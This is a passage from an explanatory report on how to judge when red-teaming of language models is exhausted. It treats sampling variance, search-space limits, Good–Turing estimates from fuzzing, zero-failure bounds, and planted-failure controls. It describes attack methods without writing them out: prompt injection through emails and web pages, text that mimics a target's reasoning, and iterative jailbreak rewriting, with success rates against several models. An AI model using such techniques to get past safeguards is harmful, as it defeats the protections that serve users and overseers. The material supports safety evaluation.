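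Testing every prompt in the pool once can still miss failures, because the model's responses vary between runs. The Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* describes how the chance of seeing no unsafe response in k tries falls as k grows. With no attack text in the prompt, or only a weak one, that chance falls slowly, in proportion to 1/kᵃ for some constant a. If a were 0.5, the team would have to quadruple the number of runs to halve it. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) varied the number of responses per prompt variant and found that success rates did not follow a fixed power law, so extrapolating from a few runs may be unreliable. Running all 10,000 prompts 150 times each would cost $75,000 at 5 cents per test.

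An edit neighbourhood extends a pool to similar texts, but it grows quickly with the number of words replaced. Lee and colleagues took replacement words from a language model that predicts a hidden word from its context. If the model gives 50 candidates for each word of a 20-word question, there are 1,000 texts one replacement away, 475,000 two away and 142.5 million three away. A team could test every single-word change to a few hundred questions, but would again depend on a surrogate to go further. The neighbourhood also leaves out every text with a different sentence structure.

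When a search uses a fixed list of strategies, its result can depend almost entirely on what is on the list. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested several Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The study applied six fixed kinds of rewriting, such as encodings, to every request, and only 17 of the 46,956 attempts on Fable 5 succeeded. It also used an attacker model that rewrote its prompts in response to the target's answers, which succeeded on 393 of the same requests. A team using only the six fixed rewritings could have tried each one on every request and still missed nearly all of these failures.

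A generator model gives almost every string some probability, but for most strings it is so small that they will never appear in a campaign. The team can therefore make a claim about how often this generator causes failures, though the rate may be very different for another generator, as the CART experiments showed.

### Prompts outside the search space

Every restriction leaves out some inputs that real users or attackers could send. For example, *Escaping Alignment* cautions that its results may not hold in other languages, some of which may be easier to attack. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites work showing that a model can behave safely on one prompt but not on another with the same meaning and a different structure.

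A conversation with ten user turns of 20 tokens each has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, before counting the target's replies. A campaign of single prompts provides no direct evidence about failures that appear only after several turns.

Tools give a model inputs that the user never typed. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the target reads while doing a task, such as an email or a web page. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained mainly to find such attacks. Its training covered web pages, emails, calendars, code files and images, and some conversations had several turns. Even this search space has a clear limit. The attacker could change only one tool response or one set of unprivileged files per task, so the space excludes an attacker who controls two sources at once.

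New strategies are the hardest omission to plan for. GPT-Red learned to write text that imitates the target's reasoning, so that the target treats planted instructions as its own conclusions. Wallace and colleagues say that this strategy was new when their model found it, although another group discovered it at about the same time. A list of known strategies compiled before then could not have included it. These attacks appeared only late in GPT-Red's training, after simpler ones, so a search that ended earlier in training would probably have missed them.

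### Exhausted for which searcher?

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured how attack success depends on the capability gap, the difference in general ability between the attacker and the target. Across more than 600 pairs of models, success followed an S-shaped curve. It was low when the target was much more capable than the attacker, rose steeply as the gap closed, and then levelled off.

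A low success rate can therefore rise quickly when a better attacker becomes available. On a logistic curve, which has this shape, if one improvement in the attacker raises success from 2 to 12 percent, a second of the same size would raise it to nearly 50 percent, with no change to the target. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that developers need to retest deployed systems when stronger open models appear, because anyone can use those models as attackers.

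The study used only four attack methods, and its authors warn that attackers trained for the task may not follow the trend. Later work supports the warning. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) made an ordinary safety-trained model a better attacker, even for goals that were not in its training.

GPT-Red is a stronger test because OpenAI built it from GPT-5.5, which makes the two easy to compare. Wallace and colleagues gave both models the same tools and ten tasks that involved getting an agent to leak data. The models made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. A measure of general capability would probably not have predicted this difference, since GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5.

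On the next target, GPT-5.6, a fixed pool of attacks and an active search gave different results. Wallace and colleagues reran attacks that people had written for a 2025 competition, and none worked. GPT-Red, attacking in the same scenarios, still succeeded in just under 4 percent of attempts. Another strong attacker could succeed more often, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and may have learned to resist that attacker specifically. The success rate could also be lower in a finished product, since the test left out system-level safeguards. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not try.

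Weak attackers can be useful too. Franco's first attacker was an open model with 32 billion parameters, presumably far less capable than Fable 5, but it succeeded on 5 percent of the requests. About half of its successes came at the first of three steps, and Franco concludes that further steps bring diminishing returns. That is a good reason to stop using this attacker in this way, but the GPT-5.5 comparison suggests that a better attacker might still find failures after this one has stopped finding them.

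Anyone who reports that a search is exhausted should therefore name the attacker model and state whether it was trained for the task and how many times it could query the target. The number of queries can matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.5 did about as well as human red-teamers when it had to write a single attack without trying it first, and considerably better when it could test its attacks on the target and revise them.

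### When the target changes

A new version of the target reopens the search even if the pool and the attacker stay the same. Franco ran two attack methods on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, and the overall success rate rose from 2.72 to 8.19 percent:

| Attack method | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One persuasive rewording of each request | 33 successes (0.4%) | 597 successes (7.6%) |
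| Repeated rewriting guided by the target's answers | 393 successes (5.0%) | 685 successes (8.8%) |

Franco also used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, so the target may not account for the whole increase. But a stronger attacker should help both methods, and the first one improved far more. Some success rates fell, including the rate for child-safety requests with repeated rewriting, which dropped from 10.2 to 5.5 percent. Franco considers the direction of the overall change reliable but not its exact size.

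Retesting only the old failures would have missed most of the new ones. Each request had one persuasive rewording per model, and at least 564 of the 597 requests whose rewording succeeded on Fable 5.1 had not succeeded this way on Fable 5. A team with a fixed pool should rerun all of it after an update if it can. Otherwise, its retest needs to include a random sample of the prompts that previously passed.

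Changes to safeguards have the same effect. Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44 percent of the attempts in this comparison and Fable 5.1 to 24 percent, and an empty response can't count as harmful. Among the attempts that received an answer, repeated rewriting succeeded 9.7 percent of the time on Fable 5 and 12.1 percent on Fable 5.1, a much smaller difference than in the table. If a developer loosens a filter, earlier tests of the prompts it used to block show only that the filter worked, not what the model will say without it.

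## Estimating the chance that the next test finds a new failure

A team can estimate the chance that the next random test will reveal a new kind of failure by counting the kinds that have turned up exactly once. The estimate is reliable when the tests are random draws from a fixed source, but it can be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more when an adaptive search picks the tests.

### Species of behaviour

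The method came to software testing from ecology. Fuzzing is automated testing that runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. Changing one character in a file can send the program down a completely different path, so smoothness helps little, but testers still have to decide when to stop. Böhme (2018), in *STADS* ("software testing as species discovery"), pointed out that ecologists have a similar problem. Someone who traps insects in a rainforest catches the common species many times but misses many of the rare ones, and has to estimate from the catch how much is missing.

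Böhme's framework treats each test as a trapped insect and each kind of behaviour as a species. For a fuzzer, a kind of behaviour is usually the path that an input takes through the code. The discovery probability is the chance that the next test produces an unseen kind of behaviour. The residual risk, the chance that the next test reveals an undiscovered bug, is no larger than the discovery probability, because a new path may not contain a bug. A red team could treat each kind of failure as a species and all harmless responses as a single, very common species.

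### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a random test finds a failure of kind i with probability pᵢ. After n tests, the discovery probability U(n) is the sum of pᵢ over the kinds that have not yet appeared. The values of pᵢ are unknown, but we can estimate U(n) without them.

The chance that kind i appears exactly once in n tests is n pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n tests could be the one that shows it and the others must all miss it. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, which ecologists call singletons, its average value is

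E[f₁] = n Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The chance that kind i is still unseen after n − 1 tests is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, so the average discovery probability at that point is

E[U(n − 1)] = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The two sums are the same. On average, f₁/n therefore equals the discovery probability one test earlier, which is very slightly higher than the current one. This is the Good–Turing estimate:

Û = f₁ / n.

Alan Turing developed the estimate f₁/n while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, as Böhme recounts. It can be explained without algebra. If any one of the n tests had come last, it would have revealed a new kind of failure only if no other test showed the same kind, which is true of exactly f₁ tests. Since random tests could have come in any order, f₁/n is a fair estimate of the chance that the last one reveals something new. This argument also covers random draws from a prompt pool without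 repeats.

Suppose a team draws 500 prompts at random from its pool of 10,000 and finds 45 failures of 22 kinds, with 12 of those kinds occurring only once. The estimated chance that the next test finds a new kind of failure is 12/500, or 2.4 percent. At that rate, about 228 of the 9,500 untested prompts would show a kind of failure new to the team, and the next 100 random tests would have a 91 percent chance of revealing at least one.

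Böhme cites a proof by Robbins that the mean squared error of the estimate is below 1/n. For 500 tests, this only limits the typical error to 4.5 percentage points, which is more than the estimate itself. The error is usually much smaller. If f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice, the typical error is roughly

√(f₁ + 2f₂) / n.

If four kinds occurred twice, that is 0.9 percentage points, so a reasonable range for the discovery probability is 0.6 to 4.2 percent.

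A team can turn the estimate into a stopping rule by choosing a threshold in advance and stopping when the estimate falls below it. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests that certification companies could set such thresholds for different levels of allowed risk. A cautious team would wait until the top of the range is below the threshold. With 500 tests and a threshold of 1 percent, three singletons would be too many for that team to stop.

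The same counts give a rough idea of how long that will take. One estimate of the number of unseen kinds is f₀ = f₁²/(2f₂), which is 18 in the example. The predicted discovery probability after m more tests is then

(f₁/n) × [n f₀ / (n f₀ + f₁)]ᵐ⁺¹.

The chance that the next test finds a new failure falls to 1 percent after about 660 more tests. Ecologists usually avoid predicting beyond twice the current sample, which here means 500 more tests. The formula for f₀ also gives a lower limit, so the team may need more than 660.

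### Results from fuzzing

Böhme tried the estimate on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, with a popular fuzzer called AFL. No crashes had occurred at either of these points:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated discovery probability | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
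| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

A tester who looked only at the last row would have stopped at 12 hours and continued at 24, the opposite of what the estimate supports. The trend in the estimate was correct, since AFL found only about 300 more paths in the remaining six days.

Estimating how many kinds exist is harder. The estimated total is about 6,370 paths from the counts at 12 hours and about 5,200 from the counts at 24 hours. The full week of testing found 5,392.

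Böhme then ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs. The ten estimates for any one program were within the same order of magnitude, while those for different programs were much further apart. This shows that the estimate is repeatable, but not that it is accurate, because all ten campaigns could share the same bias. AFL's built-in plateau rule would have ended the OpenSSL campaigns after six hours, although they went on to find about 400 more paths on average, an increase of nearly 40 percent.

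Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, checked the accuracy of each estimate by comparing it with what an equally long run of further tests found. They turned off the fuzzer's ability to learn, so that its inputs came from a fixed distribution. They ran each of eight programs 20 times, for 24 hours each time.

When the species are blocks of code, a single test can reach hundreds of new ones at once. Counting each block reached exactly once as a separate singleton makes the estimate far too high, and it can exceed 100 percent. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reached at least one singleton. In one run on FreeType, a font library, 425 blocks had been reached exactly once, but by only 59 tests. In the equally long run that followed, 58 tests reached new code.

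The choice of what to count had a large effect on when the search stopped. On the database program SQLite, with a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the correct time to stop was after 6.4 minutes. Counting tests stopped the search after 7.2 minutes, and counting blocks stopped it after 355.9 minutes. Excluding one program on which both methods stopped many hours late, the median delay was 17 percent of the correct time for counting tests and 127 percent for counting blocks.

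A red team has the same problem if one response can show several kinds of failure, such as an invented fact and a leaked address. If the 12 singletons in the example came from seven responses, the estimate should be 7/500, or 1.4 percent.

Lee and Böhme also tested four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find. Even their improved estimate was on average about 40 to 350 times the measured chance of finding a new bug, because most newly reached code is harmless. Overestimating is the safer error, but it could keep a search going long after it was worthwhile. A red team avoids this error by counting only kinds of failure. But if the team has found no failures, this method gives a meaningless estimate of zero, so the team needs the separate bounds for null results.

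### When the search learns

The derivation assumes that each pᵢ stays the same throughout the campaign. If a generator model always writes half its prompts about weapons, the estimate is still valid for that generator, but it fails if the generator's preferences change in response to results.

Most modern fuzzers change how they generate inputs as they run. They save any input that reaches new code and generate variants of it, an approach known as greybox fuzzing. Liyanage (2021), in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing*, explains that each saved input shifts the distribution of later tests, so the chance of hitting a particular bug rises during the campaign. Estimates that include the early tests therefore understate the chance of a new discovery, because those tests came from a weaker search than the one now running.

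Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, called this adaptive bias. They found that the standard estimates substantially understate the true risk in such campaigns. If an engineer stops when the estimate reaches the target, the campaign might have needed to run orders of magnitude longer for the true risk to reach it.

The bias shrinks as the fuzzer finds fewer new inputs to save, but nobody can be sure when it has gone. In Böhme's earlier experiments, one campaign seemed to have levelled off at about 2,000 paths, but after about 65 hours the number suddenly rose to 2,500.

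Böhme and his co-authors also proposed corrections, which Lee and Böhme later tested on their eight programs. One, called Reset, counts only the singletons that have appeared since the fuzzer last saved an input. Its estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program and about 2,600 on average, so relying on it would stop a search far too early. Lee and Böhme's formula divides this recent count by the number of tests in the whole campaign, which probably explains much of the error. The other, Mean Local, estimates the chance separately for each saved input and averages the results, weighted by how often the fuzzer uses each input. Its estimates were about 70 times too high on average, or about 33 times with the improved way of counting, so relying on it would waste tests.

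*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that takes short stretches of an adaptive campaign, during which the distribution changes little, and shuffles the tests within each stretch to imitate random sampling. It then fits a trend to the resulting estimates. On four of five programs, the method predicted how fast the fuzzer would reach new code with at most a tenth of the error of a standard method from ecology. A red-teaming campaign of a few hundred tests would have very little data in each stretch.

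Adaptive red-teaming can also distort the estimate by repeatedly testing known failures, which makes the search look nearly finished. Suppose a search uses 450 of its 500 tests on variants of two known failures and the other 50 on random prompts, which reveal three singletons. The estimate is 3/500, or 0.6 percent, for the whole campaign, but 3/50, or 6 percent, for the random prompts alone.

A search that requires novelty has the reverse problem. Böhme says his framework does not apply to fuzzers designed to take a new path with every test, because almost everything they find is a singleton. CART, in which each test must differ from earlier ones, has a milder version of this bias.

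### A random arm beside the search

The most dependable remedy is to run some random tests alongside the adaptive search and calculate the estimate from those alone. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, plan to start a guided fuzzer and a random one from the same inputs and compare their estimates of the total reachable code. In particular, they plan to test whether adaptive bias has become negligible once the number of kinds seen once equals the number seen twice. They published the plan before running the experiment, and they intend the random fuzzer as a check on the estimates rather than as a stopping rule.

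A red team could use it as a stopping rule. The team would set aside part of its budget for prompts drawn at random from the pool, or from a generator model whose instructions never change, and use the rest for the adaptive search as usual.

The estimate can still use the adaptive search's findings. Suppose the random arm has run 500 tests and found 12 singletons, and the adaptive search has independently found nine of those 12 kinds of failure. The adaptive search hasn't found the other three, so the chance that the next random test reveals a kind neither arm has seen is about 3/500, or 0.6 percent.

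This calculation is valid only if the adaptive search does not use the random arm's results. If it does, it will follow up the random failures and find the same kinds again. The team would then remove those kinds from the count, and the estimate would fall even though the search had found none of them on its own. The team can still follow up random failures if it does so after calculating the estimate or excludes the follow-up tests from the calculation.

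At 5 cents a test, 500 random tests cost $25. Expert review at $50 a test adds $25,000, which makes a low threshold expensive to reach. One singleton in 500 tests already gives an estimate of 0.2 percent, so a team that wants to get below 0.1 percent needs well over 1,000 random tests.

The result also applies only to random draws from that source. *Assurances in Software Testing* limits its version of the claim to attackers with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. Someone who adapts to the target's answers could reach an unseen kind of failure much sooner than random sampling would. A low estimate also does not rule out a rare but very severe kind of failure.

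### How finely to sort the failures

The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. A fuzzer can record the path through the code automatically, but a red team has to decide whether two harmful responses are the same failure. The table sorts the same 45 failures from the random sample of 500 in four ways:

| Two failures are the same kind if they share | Kinds | Seen exactly once | Estimated discovery probability |
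|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (every failure is one kind) | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| The type of harm | 8 | 1 | 0.2% |
| The type of harm and the tactic | 22 | 12 | 2.4% |
| The exact prompt | 45 | 45 | 9.0% |

Finer sorting cannot lower the estimate, because a kind with several failures may split into new singletons but a kind with one failure can't split. With a threshold of 1 percent, a team that sorts by type of harm would stop, and one that also distinguishes tactics would continue. In the last row, the estimate is the failure rate. It would stay near 9 percent however many random tests the team ran, so the search would continue until it had used up the pool.

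It is sensible to count two failures as the same kind if one fix would probably remove both. Developers who can block a tactic across all topics might sort failures by tactic. The team should write down the rule before testing starts, because someone who wants to stop testing could otherwise lower the estimate by merging a few categories. Reporting the estimate for both coarse and fine categories would show how much it depends on the sorting.

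Sorting errors have a large effect because the estimate uses only the rarest kinds. If the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of the 455 harmless responses and each gets its own label, that adds four or five false singletons and raises the estimate by about 0.9 percentage points. Merging different kinds lowers the estimate and can end the search too early. Even specialists make sorting errors with species. Böhme cites a study in which experts comparing two photographs of bumblebees could tell whether they showed the same species only 60 percent of the time. With only 12 singletons, a team can have a second person check every one, along with the kinds it has merged.

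A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, a complication that most fuzzers avoid. Böhme's framework requires the same input to produce the same kind of behaviour every time, and he suggests treating any random choices as part of the input. For a red team, a test would then be a prompt and one randomly generated response. The 2.4 percent is the chance of seeing a new kind of failure when the model answers one more random prompt once, at the same settings. If users can ask for 50 answers to the same prompt, their chance could be much higher.

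## What a search that found nothing can prove

A team that has found no failures can't use the Good–Turing estimate, but it can calculate an upper limit on how often the model fails. After 500 random tests with no failures, that limit is about 0.6 percent. An adaptive search that finds no failures gives no comparable limit, and it is good evidence of safety only if the same search reliably finds failures in models that have them.

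### The rule of three

If each random test has a probability p of failing, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. With 500 tests, p is 3/500, or 0.6 percent. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95 percent of samples of that size. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95 percent chance of being below 0.6 percent, because that probability also depends on what the team believed before testing.

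Suppose the 500 tests were random draws from the running example's pool of 10,000 prompts, and all of them passed. At 95 percent confidence, the pool could still contain up to 58 failures. If it contained only one, the team would have to test 9,500 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

Small samples give very weak limits. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports an experiment with no false positives among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9 percent on the false-positive rate. The result passed because the tolerance had been set in advance at 20 percent. The limit applies only to components sampled in the same way.

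A judge that misses failures weakens the limit further. If it catches only 10 of every 26, like the least sensitive judge in the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the limit after 500 tests with no detected failures rises from 0.6 to about 1.6 percent.

The formula also needs independent tests. Kaur, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that benchmark writers often produce many prompts from each template, so the results within a family tend to agree. With families of m prompts and a correlation of ρ within each family, n tests are worth roughly

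n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For 500 prompts in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, that is 147 tests, and the upper limit rises to about 2 percent. Random draws from a fixed pool avoid this problem if the claim is only about the pool. It returns if the team wants to generalise to prompts from other templates.

The team also has to decide whether to count prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Counting prompts gives a 95 percent range of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the failure rate. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card omits how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

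### Checking the results during the search

Most teams check results as they come in. This does no harm if the team counts every test from the first and gives up its claim at the first failure. To claim a failure rate below 1 percent, the team needs 299 tests without a failure, and checking the results after test 50 or test 200 can't change whether the first 299 pass.

The limit is no longer valid if the team can still make its claim after a failure. Suppose it keeps testing until it gets 500 results in a row without a failure. If the true failure rate is 1 percent, any particular set of 500 tests has only a 0.7 percent chance of being free of failures. But a campaign of 5,000 tests has a 27 percent chance of containing such a run, and the team would then wrongly report a rate below 0.6 percent. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) warn in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that a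 rule that may certify safety after a failure needs its own calibration.

Ordinary significance tests have the same weakness. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone who recalculates a p-value after every observation will eventually get a significant result even if there is nothing to find.

Anytime-valid methods give guarantees that hold however often the team checks and whenever it stops. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them as bets against a hypothesis. The game is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it.

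Here the hypothesis is that at least 1 percent of random tests fail. The team starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the true rate is only 0.2 percent. Each result multiplies the stake by the probability of that result at 0.2 percent, divided by its probability at 1 percent:

- a pass multiplies the stake by 0.998 / 0.99 = 1.008
- a failure multiplies it by 0.002 / 0.01 = 0.2

If the true rate is 1 percent or more, the team can't expect to gain from this game. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check after every test and claim a rate below 1 percent as soon as the stake reaches 20.

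That takes 373 clean tests, compared with 299 under the simple rule, but a failure no longer ends the attempt, because about 200 more passes make up for it. If the team had bet that the model never fails, it would need the same 299 clean tests as the simple rule, but a single failure would reduce the stake to zero. The team can also carry its stake from one batch of tests to the next, because such bets remain valid when multiplied together, as *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains.

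Bayesian conclusions, like the probabilities in Wilson's rule, need no correction for early stopping if the statistical model behind them is right. However, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that choosing test items adaptively, or a change in the AI model during testing, may undermine the stopping decision. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* says that Bayes factors, a common Bayesian measure of evidence, are unaffected by the stopping rule only under specific conditions.

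None of these corrections turns an adaptive search into a random sample. The bet above is fair only if every test has at least a 1 percent chance of failing when the hypothesis is true. If the search moves into a harmless part of the pool, the stake could grow large even though the rest of the pool contains many failures.

### How much a clean benchmark should change a team's mind

Kaur measures the evidence in a clean record by comparing two hypotheses. Under the first, the model has an unacceptable failure rate p. Under the second, it has an acceptable rate rp, where r is less than 1. After n clean tests, the odds that the model is unacceptable are multiplied by the likelihood ratio

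Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ.

A ratio of 1 would mean no evidence. For 520 tests, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, with failure rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, Λ is 0.77. If no test found a failure, a team that started with even odds would lower its probability that the model is unacceptable only from 50 to 44 percent. A model with the higher failure rate would pass all 520 tests 59 percent of the time.

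To reduce the odds to a fraction τ of their starting value, the team needs about

n = −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

clean tests. Kaur's sample sizes assume that the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one:

| Reduction in the odds | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10-fold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100-fold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

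Which row to use depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unacceptable model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a team that starts with even odds needs the 100-fold reduction.

The same formula gives a failure rate below which no benchmark of practical size is informative enough. A benchmark limited to 100,000 tests cannot achieve even a 2-fold reduction if p is below about 0.0014 percent, or a 100-fold reduction if p is below about 0.009 percent. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for harms this rare and rely instead on other kinds of evidence.

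The ceiling is a choice, however. At 5 cents per test, 100,000 tests cost $5,000 and the largest sample in the table costs about $46,000, which many developers could afford. They may have more trouble writing a million independent, relevant prompts and finding a judge that rarely misses a failure. The sample sizes also depend on how often the acceptable model fails. If it never failed, about half as many tests would be enough.

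Kaur expresses evidence in bits, where each bit doubles or halves the odds. At p = 1 percent and 520 tests, a clean record carries 3.8 bits of evidence, more than the 2.8 bits from a record with one failure. Both results favour the acceptable model, because the unacceptable one would be expected to fail about five times in 520 tests and the acceptable one between two and three times. When p is below about 0.13 percent, one failure in 520 tests counts against the model and carries more evidence than a clean record.

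### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

The tests in an adaptive campaign are neither independent nor draws from the same distribution, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first.

A single campaign of 500 tests that finds no failures counts as one trial, so the zero-failure formula with n = 1 gives an upper limit of 95 percent on the chance that another campaign of the same kind would find a failure. Treating the 500 prompts as independent trials would give an upper limit of 0.6 percent.

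One campaign can still provide strong evidence if the team knows how well the method works. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign reports a failure in an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it does so in a safe one, perhaps because of a judge's error. A clean campaign then carries

|log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]| bits.

The table shows how this affects a team that starts with even odds:

| Success against an unsafe model | Success against a safe model | Evidence from one clean campaign | Probability that the model is unsafe |
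|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.85 bits | 36% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 0 bits | 50% |

With the rates in the first row, one clean campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark tests used to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.05 percent. In the last row, the method succeeds equally often against both models, so its result can't distinguish them. A clean campaign can therefore be uninformative even if the method has a high attack success rate.

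### Testing the search on planted failures

To measure q₁, a team needs a positive control, a model it knows to be unsafe. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. A team could train a copy of the target to fail on a narrow set of prompts, then give it to testers who don't know which prompts those are. The team also needs safe models to measure q₀.

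A few control runs are not enough to establish a high success rate. If the search finds the planted failure in 9 of 10 runs, the 95 percent lower limit on q₁ is only 61 percent. With q₁ at that limit and q₀ at 10 percent, a clean campaign provides 1.2 bits of evidence, compared with 3.17 bits if q₁ were 90 percent. To show with the same confidence that q₁ is at least 90 percent, the search would have to succeed in 29 out of 29 runs.

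Without this check, an audit can miss a real weakness, as Zhou and colleagues found in a simulation. They simulated an AI system that answered science questions and made it worse at chemistry, especially at higher levels. Auditing strategies that fixed the sampling in advance, for example by testing all the subgroups equally, had little power to find this weakness, so their audits frequently ended with a pass. An auditor that knew where the weakness was could detect it with as few as 15 to 25 tests.

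Zhou and colleagues test separately whether any sufficiently large group of inputs falls below a required standard and whether this auditor's strategy will find such a group. If the evidence rejects the hypothesis that the strategy will find one, the system has passed this audit. They prove that a pass also implies that no such group exists, but only as the budget grows without limit and only if the auditor would eventually find such a group if it existed.

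They also prove that no valid procedure can reliably declare a pass before the auditor has used all the tests budgeted in advance, because a search that learns could still find the failure with its remaining tests. In their experiments, a group had to make up at least 5 percent of the inputs to count, so even a perfect auditor could pass a system with rarer failures.

Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones, so a team should plant several kinds, including some as narrow as the failures it most needs to rule out, and report q₁ for each kind. If a search finds 95 percent of the planted broad failures but only 20 percent of the narrow ones, then finding no natural failures is good evidence only against broad ones.

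### From one attempt to many

A failure rate of 0.6 percent would mean 6,000 failures in a million uses. Attackers can also try repeatedly. The team can infer little about their chances of success from a clean record unless it knows what attackers keep after each failed attempt.

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested two Gemini 1.0 models on a dangerous task with four steps. They started each model ten times from a prepared state at every step, and all 40 runs of each model failed. For the same task, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts at individual steps an agent could make before the upper limit on its chance of completing the whole task, at 97.5 percent confidence, exceeded 1 percent.

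The record covers at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, because the agent then needs four successes in a row. It covers only 10 if the agent keeps its progress and can retry each step until it succeeds. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the prepared states. The tests can't check this assumption, which could be false if the agent learns from its attempts.

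### Forecasting from near misses

A search that finds no failures records every response as a pass, although some prompts came much closer to causing a failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) recover this lost information by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then predict the largest of these probabilities among many more prompts.

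The method converts each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assumes that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three standard distributions for extreme values. In that tail, the share S of prompts with a score above ψ satisfies

ln S = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score to expect from the worst of n prompts.

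Suppose the fitted line gives a highest elicitation probability of 0.01 percent among 100 prompts and 0.1 percent among 1,000. ψ rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast is 0.56 percent for 10,000 prompts and about 2 percent for 100,000. A team could make this forecast even if sampling each prompt once had produced only harmless responses.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings for this measure, 72 percent were that close, but some large misses raised the average error to a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution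 to all the scores.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key information. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, and in 75 percent of cases the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

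These forecasts are accurate enough to show a team that failures may still appear after testing has found none, but they are a poor basis for declaring a model safe. They depend on ten prompts, and a third of the forecasts were too low. They also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so they don't cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

### Measuring rare failures directly

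Estimating how often a prompt produces a harmful response by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. If the prompt produces one once in 10,000 tries, 500 samples have a 95 percent chance of showing nothing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates probabilities of this size with only about 500 samples.

Their method, importance sampling, draws responses from an altered version of the model that produces harmful ones more often. It weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful response that is 100 times as likely in the altered version counts as one-hundredth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, so most outside testers could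 not use it on a commercial model.

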